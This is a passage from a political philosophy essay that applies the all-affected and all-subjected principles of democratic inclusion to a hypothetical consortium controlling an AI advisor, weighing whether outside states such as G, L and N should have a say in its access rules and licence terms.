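Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is needed even when the stakes are well known, because a stake shows how much a choice matters to a person but not which option the person prefers. G, for example, has farmers who sell grain and profit when the price rises. If more than 12.5 million of G's people, one in eight, voted with the members, publication would lose even with G's stake at 20. But working out how much a choice matters to someone is hard without comparing how they would do under each option, which usually reveals the better one for them. An advisor that could measure stakes accurately would probably also know which option was better for each person. The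 remaining reason to vote would be respect for people as judges of their own lives, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey also value.

These shares apply if people vote individually. If G's government cast its 57.1% as a block, G would decide alone and the ten members would have no power, just as A's partners have none when votes follow payment. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that voting weight and real power can differ in small electorates, but think the difference matters little in large ones.

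Blocks also complicate equal votes. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) ask how many votes the delegates of groups of different sizes should have if every individual is to have equal influence. They find that votes should be proportional to the square root of each group's population if preferences are independent, but close to proportional to population itself if opinion divides along group lines. Grain prices divide people by country, so an equal-influence rule would leave G near 6.25%.

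### The case for equal votes

In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren agrees that claims to inclusion grow with the interests at stake but thinks weighted votes could never be legitimate. People in democracies see an equal vote as public recognition of their equal worth, and they would take unequal votes to mean that there are different classes of citizen. Weighted votes might also undermine support for public services, because the people who bear the cost of helping others would lose influence to those they help.

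Warren would keep votes equal and let other kinds of influence vary. All citizens have an equal right to schooling for their children, for example, but parents get an additional voice through parent-teacher associations. People also use their equal rights unequally, mostly on matters important to them.

This works better within a state than in the consortium, because G's people don't have an equal vote there. Even if they did, and every one of them voted, they would win only if fewer than 100 million of the members' 1.5 billion people voted, a turnout below 7%.

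Other defenders of equal votes argue from status. Christiano argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that a democratic assembly realises public equality by giving each person an equal say. Li (2022) defends equal suffrage by appeal to equal moral standing and stresses people's interest in being equal authors of their polity. Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny object that unequal voting weights would lead to unequal relations between citizens. If they are right, having a vote that counts for less harms a person even when the outcome is good for her.

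Bengtson (2020) argues in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* that people with unequal voting weights can still relate as moral, epistemic, social and empirical equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just. The 2022 paper on baselines compares equal votes with a system in which everyone has one vote except the worst-off person, who has two. It is hard to find a democratic reason to abolish the extra vote, since it barely changes anyone else's chance to protect their interests. People with equal votes can also relate as unequals, as when a white majority always votes together and a black minority always loses.

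This comparison gives less support to a weight of 20 for 100 million people, which would change who wins. But the reason for the extra weight matters. Extra votes for white people in a racist society would express the belief that they are superior, while extra weight for G on harvest forecasts would express only that its people have more at stake in them. G's people would have less weight on rules that hardly affected them, and the same formula would apply to everyone.

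The argument from status seems strongest among people who share a state and decide most things together, partly because their stakes are likely to even out over time. The members' citizens and G's people mainly share the effects of one AI advisor, so vote weights that vary by subject are easier to defend in the consortium than in a national election, but only if people on both sides trust the figures behind them.

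### Who measures the stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are fixed, a weighted vote is no easier to manipulate than an ordinary majority vote, and nobody gains by voting against their real preference. The incentive to cheat arises earlier, when the weights are set. If G's true stake is 5 but G persuades everyone that it is 20, the consortium publishes the forecasts at a net loss of 1,000 million units. If the true figure is 20 but the members get it recorded as 5, the forecasts stay private, at a net loss of 500 million. The members could also exaggerate their own stakes. Claiming 2 units per head would cut G's share from 57.1% to 40%, with G's own figure still at 20.

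States could change their real stakes too. If G built large grain stores, a price rise would hurt it less and its share of the vote would fall. L's share of votes on licence terms would grow as its ministries came to rely more on the advisor. The rule would slightly reward vulnerability, though nobody would let people go hungry to win votes.

The unit used to measure stakes could also decide the result. Grain traders in A might say that publication would cost them billions. Angell and Huseby respond to this kind of worry by arguing that the amount of money at stake is not necessarily connected to the strength of an interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people will still have more influence than some poor people, because the rich people have more interests.

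Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of social justice. Angell and Huseby object that this would base a person's stake on how far she falls short of what justice would give her, so a poor person whom a decision barely affects could outweigh someone whose whole life depends on it. This seems to misread the formula, which gives no weight to a person who does equally well under both options, however poor she is. Angell and Huseby's stronger objection is that people disagree about justice, and a measure that builds in one theory settles the disagreement before anyone votes, as in the grain example, where whoever chose f would also choose the winner.

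### Asking the advisor

The advisor might be the best judge of how much a decision would affect people. It could estimate the price of bread in G next March if members read the forecast first, and the price if everyone read it at the same time. In the Scientist AI design, these would be ordinary questions about probability. But somebody has to give the advisor a rule for a value judgment: how many people's slightly cheaper food should count for as much as one family's missed meals.

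At present the consortium chooses the rules for measuring stakes. Suppose it adopts rules under which the advisor puts G's stake at 5. G gets 25% of the votes, and the members can use their 75% to keep the rules. If the consortium had started with rules that put G's stake at 20, G would have 57.1% of the votes and could keep those rules. Each set of rules creates an electorate that will probably approve of it, so that approval is not evidence that the rules are right. Lagerspetz raises a related objection, that the all-affected principle cannot provide a starting point outside existing institutions.

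Brighouse and Fleurbaey, like Estlund, deny that greater knowledge entitles anyone to formal power, but they let experts influence a decision by offering reasons that voters accept. The advisor would have this kind of influence if it published its estimates with its reasoning and let people adopt or reject them. If its estimates set the voting weights automatically, it would not have to persuade anyone.

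Independent checks would help with the factual part. Statisticians from outside the consortium could compare predicted prices with actual ones, but they would see prices only under the option the consortium chose. To get around this, the consortium could publish the forecasts in randomly chosen years and keep them private in the others. The checkers would know less than the advisor and might miss a subtle bias. That may not matter if G's true stake is 20, because the estimate would have to be a quarter too low to change the result. If the true stake is 16, an error of about 6% is enough. Comparing prices also cannot test the choice of f.

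Fung imagines that courts and citizens' juries might one day settle disputes about who should have influence, though he thinks a full system of such bodies is currently as fanciful as a world government. A single panel for one consortium would be less ambitious, and it could avoid circularity if its seats were divided between members and outsiders in proportions that didn't depend on the advisor's estimates. Someone would still have to choose the proportions, but both sides could at least see and dispute them.

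Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that needs no outside measurement of stakes. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. If the members' citizens spread theirs evenly over 20 access rules while G's people put everything on the forecasts, G wins by the equivalent of 100 million votes to 75 million. The members could win by putting more than one-fifteenth of their power on grain, but they would have less left for other rules. Angell and Huseby admit that this might be easier to run than proportional weights, but object that people affected equally by a decision can end up with unequal say over it. G's people would have no voting power left for a rule on pathogens, which could matter to them as much as to anyone else.

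Broad categories fixed in advance seem more practical. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend the voting age as one such category. Age is an imperfect sign of competence, but it is publicly defensible and carries no stigma, since most children mature at similar ages. The consortium could likewise give a weight of 20 on harvest forecasts to people in any state that imports more than half its grain, and a weight of 1 to everyone else. Anyone could check the trade figures, and nobody would have to collect data on individual households, a practice Angell and Huseby mention as a possible threat to privacy.

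The categories would be crude, since G's grain farmers would get the same weight as the people who buy their bread. The weight given to each category would still matter as much as before. A weight of 10 gives G 40% of the vote and a weight of 20 gives it 57.1%, so founders who know G's population could pick the winner in advance. This would be harder if they had to set one scale of weights for grain, epidemics, rivers and everything else at once, because a member that is safe from food shortages may be badly exposed to the next epidemic.

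## A say for everyone subject to the rules

Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom a body's decisions bind or coerce should have a say in them, so nobody has to measure how much each person stands to gain or lose. If country A bans smoking in restaurants, every diner there gets a say because they all have to obey. A tobacco grower in country N may lose more from the ban than any diner, but he gets no say because A hasn't ordered him to do anything.

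The usual argument for the principle is that a democracy is a people governing itself. In a chapter of Bowman's volume, Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius connect this with Rousseau and Kant's idea that autonomous agents must give laws to themselves. Andrić quotes Dahl's further argument that it is unfair for people to impose laws on others that they don't have to obey themselves. Both arguments concern power over a person rather than effects on her. A government that orders her to do something, and will punish her for refusing, seems to owe her a justification that it may not owe to someone who only loses money through its choices.

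The principle also seems to produce much smaller electorates than the all-affected principle. Most people live under one government at a time, so it appears to give each of them a vote in one place. Goodin and Arrhenius think this apparent match with existing electorates is an important part of its appeal. Defenders have therefore tested the principle by how well it fits present practice, and critics have used the same test against them.

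### Being bound and being coerced

Andrić separates two versions of this view. On the first, a person should have a right to take part in a decision if and only if it legally binds her. On the second, she should have that right if and only if the state that implements the decision exposes her to coercion. The two versions usually include the same people. For example, a driver who has a legal duty to stop at a red light also faces a fine for driving through it.

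Law and coercion can exist separately, however. In *Three Conceptions of Law in Democratic Theory*, Beckman (2022) argues that law need not rest on coercion, using the example of members of parliament, who have a legal duty to follow the procedure for passing laws but cannot be prosecuted for breaking it. Coercion need not involve law either, because a highway robber who demands a traveller's money coerces him without setting a rule for future cases.

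On Beckman's account, a rule counts as law if it belongs to a system that has rules for making and changing its rules, and if somebody has the authority to settle what the rules require. Table manners don't qualify, because nobody enacts them. The rules of a sports club, a housing association or a corporation can qualify, and when they do, the people under them have a claim to help make them. Beckman rejects the objection that only state law matters enough to require democracy because it is almost impossible to escape. Importance can't settle which bodies the principle covers, Beckman argues, because we first need to know which bodies make law. The consortium is not a state, but it might make law in this sense. It is harder to say whether giving advice can subject anyone to anything.

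Goodin and Arrhenius also consider a reading on which people are subject to a law if a court could hold them answerable for breaking it, even if nobody is likely to prosecute them. On this reading, a state that outlaws an act wherever it is committed claims everyone in the world as a subject.

### Tourists, foreign residents and expatriates

Suppose a tourist from N is visiting A for a week that includes election day. A's laws bind her and its police can arrest her, so both of Andrić's versions of the principle give her a vote. Most people think she shouldn't have one. Andrić replies that every theory of the demos has this problem, since A's decisions also affect her while she is there. He thinks that being governed by A for a week is some reason to let her vote, but that other reasons plausibly outweigh it.

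David Miller explains the tourist's exclusion by her consent, since she accepted A's laws by coming. Goodin and Arrhenius make a similar argument about people who might one day move to a country, comparing them to someone who builds a house beside a factory that already emits fumes and so can't claim compensation from the owner. But this argument would also exclude a nurse from G who settled in A ten years ago knowing what the laws were, and she seems to have a much better claim to vote than the tourist. Both versions of the principle give her a vote. Andrić calls it an open question whether foreign residents should have one, so this doesn't count against either version.

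The third case is a citizen of A who has retired to N. Andrić raises the question of expatriates without settling it, but the definitions imply that he should vote only on laws of A that still bind or coerce him, perhaps a tax on his pension. Many democracies let their expatriates vote on everything. Goodin and Arrhenius think people rightly object when voters are not subject to the laws they help make. Their starkest example is apartheid South Africa, where only people who weren't black could vote on laws that governed only black people.

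A more institutional version of the principle handles the tourist better. The political theorist Eva Erman gives equal influence to people subject to a state's laws "systematically and over time". This excludes the tourist and includes the nurse. It also excludes the retired man if most of A's laws no longer apply to him. Andrić describes Erman's condition as requiring that the state's decisions *normally* bind or coerce the person.

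### Lazyland's traffic law

Andrić's own objection to the first two versions uses two imaginary countries. Bureaucracia has a detailed traffic law. Lazyland admires it and, to save trouble, passes a one-sentence law making Bureaucracia's traffic law valid in Lazyland too. Bureaucracia then plans a speed limit, which the people of Lazyland oppose.

The speed limit will legally bind Lazylanders, so the first version gives them a vote on it in Bureaucracia. Andrić thinks this is plainly wrong. Bureaucracia is governing itself, and its speed limit binds Lazyland only because Lazyland chose to copy it. Excluding rules that bind people only indirectly wouldn't solve the problem, because a judge's sentence also binds only indirectly, through the law that gives the judge power, and it still needs democratic authority.

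On a charitable reading, the coercion version avoids this problem because Lazyland's own police enforce the limit. So Andrić adds an agreement under which Bureaucracia's police patrol Lazyland's roads and fine speeding drivers. Bureaucracia now coerces Lazylanders, so the coercion version gives them a vote on Bureaucracia's speed limit, which Andrić thinks is just as wrong.

In both cases, the version based on normal subjection gives the answer he considers right, since Bureaucracia doesn't normally govern Lazyland. But this version fails if Bureaucracia declares its traffic law valid in Lazyland and sends in its police uninvited. The people of Lazyland should then have a say, but they get none under this version because they are not normally Bureaucracia's subjects.

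| Who gets a vote? | Legally bound | Coerced | Normally subject | Common or Andrić's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Settled foreigner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Expatriate | Only on laws that still bind him | Only on laws the state can still enforce against him | No, if most laws no longer reach him | Disputed |
| Lazylander, local police | Yes | No | No | No |
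| Lazylander, invited foreign police | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lazylander, uninvited law and police | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Andrić concludes that there are strong reasons to reject the principle unless someone finds a better version. He kept its basic idea, though, and later defended the principle in a chapter in Bowman's volume by arguing that self-government is part of the concept of democracy.

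His diagnosis of the Lazyland case suggests a way to repair the principle. Lazylanders can end their subjection by repealing their own one-sentence law, which he says is the proper remedy. The principle could therefore leave out people who can end their subjection through a vote they already have. This would exclude Lazylanders who borrowed the law but include those who had it forced on them. It would also still include the nurse, who can leave A but can't vote to change its laws. The repair would be less convincing if Lazyland came to depend so heavily on the arrangement that it couldn't realistically repeal the law.

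### Whether a border coerces the people outside it

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that anyone who accepts the democratic case for votes at home has to reject the common view that a self-governing country may decide alone whom to admit. His first premise is that a state must justify its coercive power democratically to everyone it coerces. Even if an enlightened autocrat had good reasons for every law, that would not be enough, because the people under the laws must be able to take part, as free and equal persons, in making them. His second premise is that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens. He concludes that the state owes foreigners a say in its border policy.

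The argument also assumes that "everyone" in the first premise means all persons, not just citizens. Abizadeh argues that restricting it to citizens is incoherent, partly because voting on membership leads to a regress and partly because any decision about who counts as a citizen exercises power over the people it leaves out. He concludes that the demos is in principle unbounded, though separate countries may still be justified within it.

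The first premise rests on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of autonomy, which requires adequate mental capacities, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from the will of others. Abizadeh argues that coercion always invades independence, even when it leaves someone with an adequate range of options. A slave with a kind master, for example, may have plenty of good options and still be under threat of a beating if he tries to leave.

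The second premise can be true even of someone in N who has never wanted to visit A, because Abizadeh distinguishes being subject to coercion from actually being coerced. A's border law subjects this person to coercion when A tells him it will use force if he enters without permission, the threat gives him a reason to stay away and is made for that purpose, and he believes A can and will carry it out. A actually coerces him only if he stays away partly because of the threat. Someone who slips across the border, or never wanted to come, has still been under the threat. A law against murder likewise applies to people who would never kill, and they still have a right to a say in it.

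Abizadeh doesn't conclude that A must open its borders. Citizens and foreigners could control them together, or an international body in which foreigners had a voice could give control to the citizens. He suggests a small say for foreigners to whom entry is worth little, a larger one for those who need entry to have decent options, and perhaps the largest for citizens. The political theorist Michael Walzer had argued that a community needs control over admission to keep its character and govern itself. Abizadeh answers that Walzer takes for granted who belongs to the self-governing group, but he allows that a vulnerable minority may sometimes need the power to close its borders.

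Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that coercion differs from prevention, and that preventing someone from doing one thing need not undermine their autonomy. In his view, border controls may restrict foreigners' freedom without giving them a right to help make those controls. In one of his examples, Jane tells Peter that she won't have dinner with him if he picks a particular Thai restaurant. Peter can't have that evening with her, but he has plenty of other options, so we wouldn't say she coerced him. Miller accepts that prevention needs democratic justification when it leaves a person without an adequate range of options, so a refugee with nowhere else to go might have a claim even on his view.

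In *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), Abizadeh changes the example. If Jane credibly threatens to kill or imprison Peter for going to the Thai restaurant, she coerces him, even though he can still go to every other restaurant in town. States enforce borders with threats of force, so this version is the better comparison. Abizadeh also points out that Miller's distinction would exempt much ordinary law, since laws against murder and trespass only prevent people from doing particular things and leave them many other options. If prevention needs no democratic justification, a government could write much of its criminal code without giving its citizens a vote.

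Miller also described a neighbour who keeps trying to get into one's house. The homeowner does not owe him a vote before calling the police. Abizadeh agrees, but argues the neighbour should have had a say in the trespass law that the police enforce.

Abizadeh seems right that a threat of force remains coercive even when it rules out only one action, but it is less certain that every such threat entitles the person threatened to a say. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* proposes that a state owes democratic legitimation only to people subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. This condition excludes tourists, who chose to come and will soon leave. It less clearly excludes someone in N, who never chose A's border law and may face it all her life. To exclude her, the condition would probably have to mean subjection to a state's laws in general, and Lazyland's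 uninvited police show the risk of that reading. Even if Abizadeh is right, the person in N gets a say only in A's border law, not in its smoking ban.

### Laws that reach across borders

The principle produces small electorates only if laws apply solely within a state's borders, and many don't. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists, and states have traditionally claimed the power to try pirates of any nationality. According to Andrić, Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide* (2016) that such laws subject people all over the world. The legal version of the principle would then give all of them a vote on those laws.

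Suppose A makes it a crime for anyone in the world to steal a copy of the advisor's software. The law binds all 8.2 billion people, so all of them should vote on it, and A's 340 million people would make up about 4% of the electorate.

Goodin and Arrhenius argue that it is presumptuous for A to claim authority over people in N, and doubly presumptuous to do so without offering them a vote, even if A has no real authority over them and its law only purports to bind them. Basing the vote on coercion instead of legal duty doesn't easily solve the problem either. If an Australian runs a betting site in Sweden against Swedish law, the Swedish authorities may be unable to jail him, but they can still shut down the site. Goodin examined the ways of separating coercion from legal duty and concluded that each one makes the electorate either too large or too small.

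Andrić accepts that everyone in the world should have a vote on laws that apply worldwide, because a state that governs foreigners without giving them a voice is not practising self-government. He denies that this turns the all-subjected principle into the all-affected principle, because a state can stop making such laws. Under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, stopping would not shrink the electorate, because people who would be affected by laws the state could have made should also get a vote.

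But even when a law seems to apply only within one country, who is subject to it depends on how the law is read. The US conscription law of 1917 required men aged 21 to 30 to register. On a narrow reading, it bound only those men, so only they should have voted on it. The same reading would give polluters a vote on a law against polluting a river, but not the people who drink the water. On a wide reading, the conscription law put everyone on earth under a conditional duty to register if they were men of that age living in the United States, so everyone should have voted.

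Goodin and Arrhenius find that a mixed reading comes closest to present practice. It treats residence as a condition for being subject to the law at all, and age and sex as conditions within the duty it imposes, so all residents vote and nobody else does. But this assumes that electorates should follow territory, which the principle was supposed to show. The electorate also depends on when a law must bind someone for them to have a vote. A 17-year-old will soon be old enough for a law about 18-year-olds, and an Australian might move to Sweden next year. Counting only people whom a law binds immediately shrinks the electorate, while counting anyone it might someday bind expands it well beyond the residents.

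Another question is how many laws a person's vote should cover. Real electorates vote on everything their state decides. If being subject to one of A's laws were enough for a vote on all of them, the law on stolen software would let the whole world vote on A's schools. Miller would give a vote only to people subject to a significant proportion of a state's laws. Goodin and Arrhenius reply that laws can't be counted sensibly, since a parliament can put the same duties into one act or twenty. Asking instead how important the laws are to a person means asking how much they affect her, which the all-subjected principle was meant to avoid.

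How close the principle comes to including everyone therefore depends on whether people get votes law by law. If they do, everyone votes on a few laws of worldwide reach, which is far short of Goodin's "virtually everything". That result is still awkward for anyone who recommended the principle because it matched existing electorates, but much less so for Andrić, who is willing to call existing practice undemocratic. A could reduce the electorate for its software law from 8.2 billion to roughly its own 340 million people by rewording the law to cover only thefts committed by people in A, but it would then have no law under which to prosecute a thief in N.

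## Whether giving advice can subject anyone

Laws tell people what to do, but the advisor only answers questions, and nobody breaks a rule by ignoring an answer. Under the all-subjected principle, only people whom a body binds or coerces should have a say in its decisions. It may therefore seem that nobody should have a say in how the consortium runs the advisor, however much the answers change their lives. The consortium could then accept the principle in full and still give outsiders no say.

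### Reasons to believe and reasons to obey

Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher who wrote the standard modern account of authority, asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He separates practical authority, which gives people reasons to act as it directs, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe something. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz gives the examples of a meteorologist, who is a theoretical authority on the weather, and a police officer directing traffic, who is a practical authority. A driver who ignores the forecast may get wet, but only ignoring the officer counts as disobedience.

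Advice can replace a person's own judgement just as an order can, so the difference between them is less clear than it seems. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes Raz's remark that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence. Raz's account of practical authority similarly holds that a directive should replace some of the subject's other reasons rather than be added to them. A directive is normally legitimate if she is likely to comply better with the reasons she already has by following it than by relying on her own judgement.

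The advisor would often pass this test. L's health minister might save more lives by doing whatever it suggests, but Estlund argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that inferring authority from expertise is a mistake, the expert/boss fallacy. Peter adds in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. The advisor might have that expertise on questions of fact, but Estlund's objection would still apply.

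McMyler's paper suggests a simpler answer. Raz's test applies only to directives that somebody has already issued, so it can't turn anything else into a directive. A gardener who copies her neighbour's methods because she trusts him more than herself isn't obeying him, since he hasn't told her to do anything. On Raz's account, people exercise authority through acts such as orders and statutes, which they generally perform only when they want to change what others have reason to do. Estimating the chance of rain is not such an act. The advisor therefore has, at most, theoretical authority, but the people who run it or use it may have practical authority as well.

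### A farmer who may ignore the answer

Suppose L's agriculture ministry lets farmers ask the advisor questions, and the advisor tells a barley farmer that the best date to sow is 3 April. He waits until 20 April and loses a tenth of his crop. He has made a mistake, but he hasn't disobeyed anyone and nobody will punish him. Even following the advisor's answers every year without thinking would not subject him to anybody in the legal or coercive sense.

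In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between 'Governance of AI' and 'Governance by AI'*, Erman and Furendal (2023) use the first phrase for the laws and standards that steer the technology and the second for institutions that govern people with the help of AI systems. In their view, even a chatbot or a recommendation algorithm governs us softly, although we are free to reject its guidance. An insurer's risk profile or a welfare agency's automated decision governs people in a more consequential way.

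If soft guidance counted as subjection, the farmer would have a claim to help govern the advisor, his newspaper and any friend whose advice he takes. It seems better to count him as subjected only if he cannot realistically refuse the guidance or somebody enforces it.

### L and the terms of its licence

L's ministries are in a different position, because they must follow the licence's terms. Suppose the licence forbids them to pass answers to other countries, lets the consortium's auditors inspect their records, and allows the consortium to change the terms at 30 days' notice. These terms may well count as law in Beckman's sense, since the consortium has a procedure for changing them and can appoint somebody to settle what they require.

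People accept terms from software companies without asking for a vote on them, but they can usually take the company to an independent court, vote for a parliament that regulates it, and switch to a competitor. L also signed, but it can do none of these if the consortium interprets its own licences and nobody else offers anything as good.

L's freedom to cancel weakens its claim to a say in the licence but doesn't remove it. Lazyland could also repeal its one-sentence traffic law, but Bureaucracia wrote its speed limit for its own roads, whereas the consortium writes the licence for L. If L helped to write the licence, it would only be sharing in making rules for its own ministries.

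Erman and Furendal's comparison of the EU with Microsoft also supports L. Both have adopted similar, rather vague ideals for AI, but only the EU's rules come through what the paper calls a chain of legitimacy, in which citizens elect parliaments that authorise or delegate power to other bodies. Microsoft's guidelines may influence the technology more, but no such chain connects them to the people they affect. The consortium has a chain to the citizens of its ten members, assuming they are democracies, but to L it looks more like Microsoft.

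Publishing the terms or inviting comments would not be enough to change this. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, argue that companies can strengthen accountability and transparency but currently lack the right kind of authority to democratise global AI governance. L's government would need a share in revising the licence, but this ground gives it no say in unrelated rules, such as those on harvest forecasts.

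It is less clear that the consortium coerces L. The penalty for breaking the terms is suspension, and a threat to stop advising someone is normally no more coercive than Jane's refusal to have dinner with Peter. That comparison is much harder to defend when suspension would close L's hospitals.

### A government that turns answers into law

Suppose a new fever reaches L. The health ministry asks the advisor how long patients should isolate, and it answers that ten days would prevent 95% of further infections. L's parliament makes ten days the law, and the police fine people who leave home early. The parliament subjects those people to the rule, and the advisor plays the same part as a medical textbook would. Erman and Furendal allow a parliament to rely on AI in this way, but they deny that an AI system could be the ultimate source of political authority, because they think democracy is valuable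 as self-determination and not only as a way to reach good decisions.

Now suppose that L's parliament, to save time, makes the isolation period equal to the advisor's latest estimate. If the estimate rises from 10 days to 14, every patient must stay home for four more days, though nobody in L chose 14. McMyler's discussion of Raz helps explain how this could happen without a command. A person can make a binding contract without realising it, because signing a document is the type of act people usually use to bind themselves. Similarly, an estimate can change L's law because L's parliament has given estimates that effect.

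Erman and Furendal consider whether people could authorise an AI system to decide for them, as they authorise members of parliament. They reply that this assumes somebody has already set the agenda, when the people bound by the rules ought to set it together. L's law would come closer to meeting this standard if parliament set the aim, such as preventing 95% of infections, and left the advisor to choose only the number of days in isolation. But the consortium would still gain power over L's patients, because its staff could lengthen the isolation period by changing how the advisor counts infections, without anyone in L voting on it.

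Even a law that leaves the final decision to people may not keep them in charge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. As Rost reads the decision, the score could inform a sentence but not determine it. He argues that this distinction holds as long as judges can reach their own conclusions, which was easy enough with COMPAS, since later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Overruling a superhuman advisor would usually be a mistake, and a minister who did so and turned out to be wrong would have a lot to explain. Ministers might therefore keep the power to refuse its advice but almost never use it.

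### No access and no rival

If the consortium refuses G a licence, G loses a great deal, but the consortium hasn't ordered it to do anything. If Abizadeh's argument about borders carries over, G's people could claim a say in laws that threaten them with prison for breaking into the system, but that say would not give them a right to use it.

G's position changes if the consortium also forbids outsiders from building a rival advisor and threatens to seize the equipment of any state that tries. All 6.7 billion people outside the consortium would then be subject to a rule backed by force, which would give them a claim to a say in the ban under both the legal and the coercive versions of the principle. This includes the people of N, who have no plans to build an advisor but still live under the threat.

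Strictly, the claim covers the ban and not the access rules, but the two are hard to separate. Without a ban, G could respond to the refusal by building an advisor with other outsiders. The ban removes that option, so the refusal decides whether G can consult such a system at all. The consortium would probably defend the ban by arguing that one well-guarded advisor is safer than several, and G could reasonably ask what its people get in return for giving up the alternative. Miller's exception for people left without an adequate range of options might then cover G. A say in the ban would be worth little to G if it excluded any discussion of access.

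### When refusal is no longer realistic

Suppose L has used the advisor for ten years. Its planners have retired, its universities no longer train new ones, and its hospitals and power grid depend on the advisor's answers. L may still ignore any answer, but returning to human planning would cause a year of power cuts. Its legal position has not changed, so the legal version still gives L a say only in the licence terms.

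The republican tradition in political philosophy gives L a stronger complaint. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with a person arbitrarily, even one that is never used. The consortium could triple L's fee or add hospital planning to the subjects that the advisor refuses to discuss. Its officials may be too kind to do either, but L's ministers would still have to stay on good terms with them.

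Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls this freedom "independency", because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency. The distinction applies to L, which is unfree because other people can decide to cut off the accurate answers it relies on. The reliance alone does not make L unfree, just as relying on rain does not make a farmer unfree. In the republican view that Pettit describes, any domination reduces freedom to some degree, so L starts losing freedom long before it becomes completely dependent. Niko Kolodny, whose challenge Pettit discusses, objects to subordination rather than domination, but L's ministers could probably complain of that too.

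Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, apply a similar idea to existing AI systems. They start from political theorist Iris Marion Young's view that people are dominated if others can determine "without reciprocation the conditions of their action", whether through direct orders or through the structural consequences of what those others do. Search engines and social media feeds seem to fit this definition, because many people can hardly avoid using them and their algorithms select the information those people act on. On this view, the remedy for domination is reciprocal control, so the people whose actions a system shapes should govern it democratically, to the extent that it shapes them.

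Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer. Letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups kept it as it was. People may value being able to change a result even when they don't want to, which would matter to ministries that nearly always follow the advisor. But as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, participants may have discovered that the division was already the best available. The experiment also measured perceived fairness, which can differ from actual fairness.

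The argument requires more than consultation. The consortium might consult L's doctors to improve the advisor's medical answers but make none of the changes L wants. Wielinga and Buijsman call this kind of one-sided benefit epistemic exploitation. They propose reducing the risk by paying participants and involving them mainly in governing a system, which gives them control over it, and less in designing it.

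Wielinga and Buijsman treat it as somewhat open how strongly a system must shape people's actions before they have this claim, but they assume that less than total control is enough. The threshold matters because if any influence were enough, a newspaper would dominate its readers, and the all-subjected principle would become the all-affected principle.

Young's definition sets some limit, because it concerns lasting institutional conditions, not single events. One lucky grain purchase by a member would not put G under domination. An access rule that lets members read the forecast first every year comes closer to domination, since G has to buy grain every year. But the rule is only one of the conditions under which G buys, along with rainfall, fuel prices and exporters' decisions. G looks like a borderline case of domination, while L in its tenth year is a fairly clear one.

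Domination does not automatically justify giving someone a vote, either. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2017), in *Freedom as Non-domination and Democratic Inclusion*, point out that republicans explain in detail why democratic procedures counter domination but say little about whom those procedures protect. The consortium could reduce its power over L by promising five years' notice of any suspension, which would give L time to train planners. But if the consortium could withdraw the promise at will, L would still depend on its goodwill, so L would need at least a veto over changes to the promise.

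### Whether L's own voters are enough

The consortium could answer that L's own government does the subjecting. L's parliament wrote the isolation law and L's police enforce it. L's government also bought the licence and let its planners retire without replacing them. L's voters can already remove that government, so a say in the consortium would let them influence the same decisions twice. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss a related argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that AI never has pervasive effects by itself, because it always works within an institution that already has the relevant power. Where that institution is a democratic state, further democratic control of AI may be redundant.

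Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a law settles only some of the choices that affect people. A parliament that requires watermarks on AI-generated text has not decided that companies may replace their translators with AI. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system would not dominate citizens if the citizens' elected government had ordered its use, but they note that civil servants in Dutch municipalities often develop such systems at their own discretion. The same problem could arise in L, and L's own parliament could fix it.

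L's parliament could not remove the consortium's control over what parliament can learn. Suppose parliament has to choose a new type of power station. The advisor could describe a design that costs half as much as any other, but the access rules withhold it as sensitive. Parliament debates coal and gas and chooses gas. Nobody ordered it to, and L's voters can punish the government for the choice. But they can't sensibly punish it for passing over a design it never saw, and the people who withheld the design don't answer to L's voters.

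Every government depends to some extent on what others choose to publish. A foreign journal that rejects an engineer's paper might also leave L without a cheaper power station, and nobody would call L subject to the journal. But the engineer can send the paper elsewhere, and L can consult other engineers. The comparison gets weaker as the consortium becomes L's only source, whether because the advisor is better than every human expert, because L has lost its own experts, or because rivals are banned. It also matters whether L knows that something is missing. L's parliament can at least protest if the advisor marks each question that the access rules prevent it from answering fully, but it won't know to protest if the advisor offers only coal and gas with no sign of a gap.

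The consortium's objection seems right about L's isolation law and its choice of power station, which L's voters should decide on their own. It fails for the rules on what the advisor withholds, because L's voters have no power over the people who write those rules.

### The claims of L, G and N

The versions of the principle give the three outsiders these claims to a say:

| Version | L | G | N |
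|---|---|---|---|
| Legally bound | Yes, on its licence terms | Only on a ban on rivals | Only on a ban on rivals |
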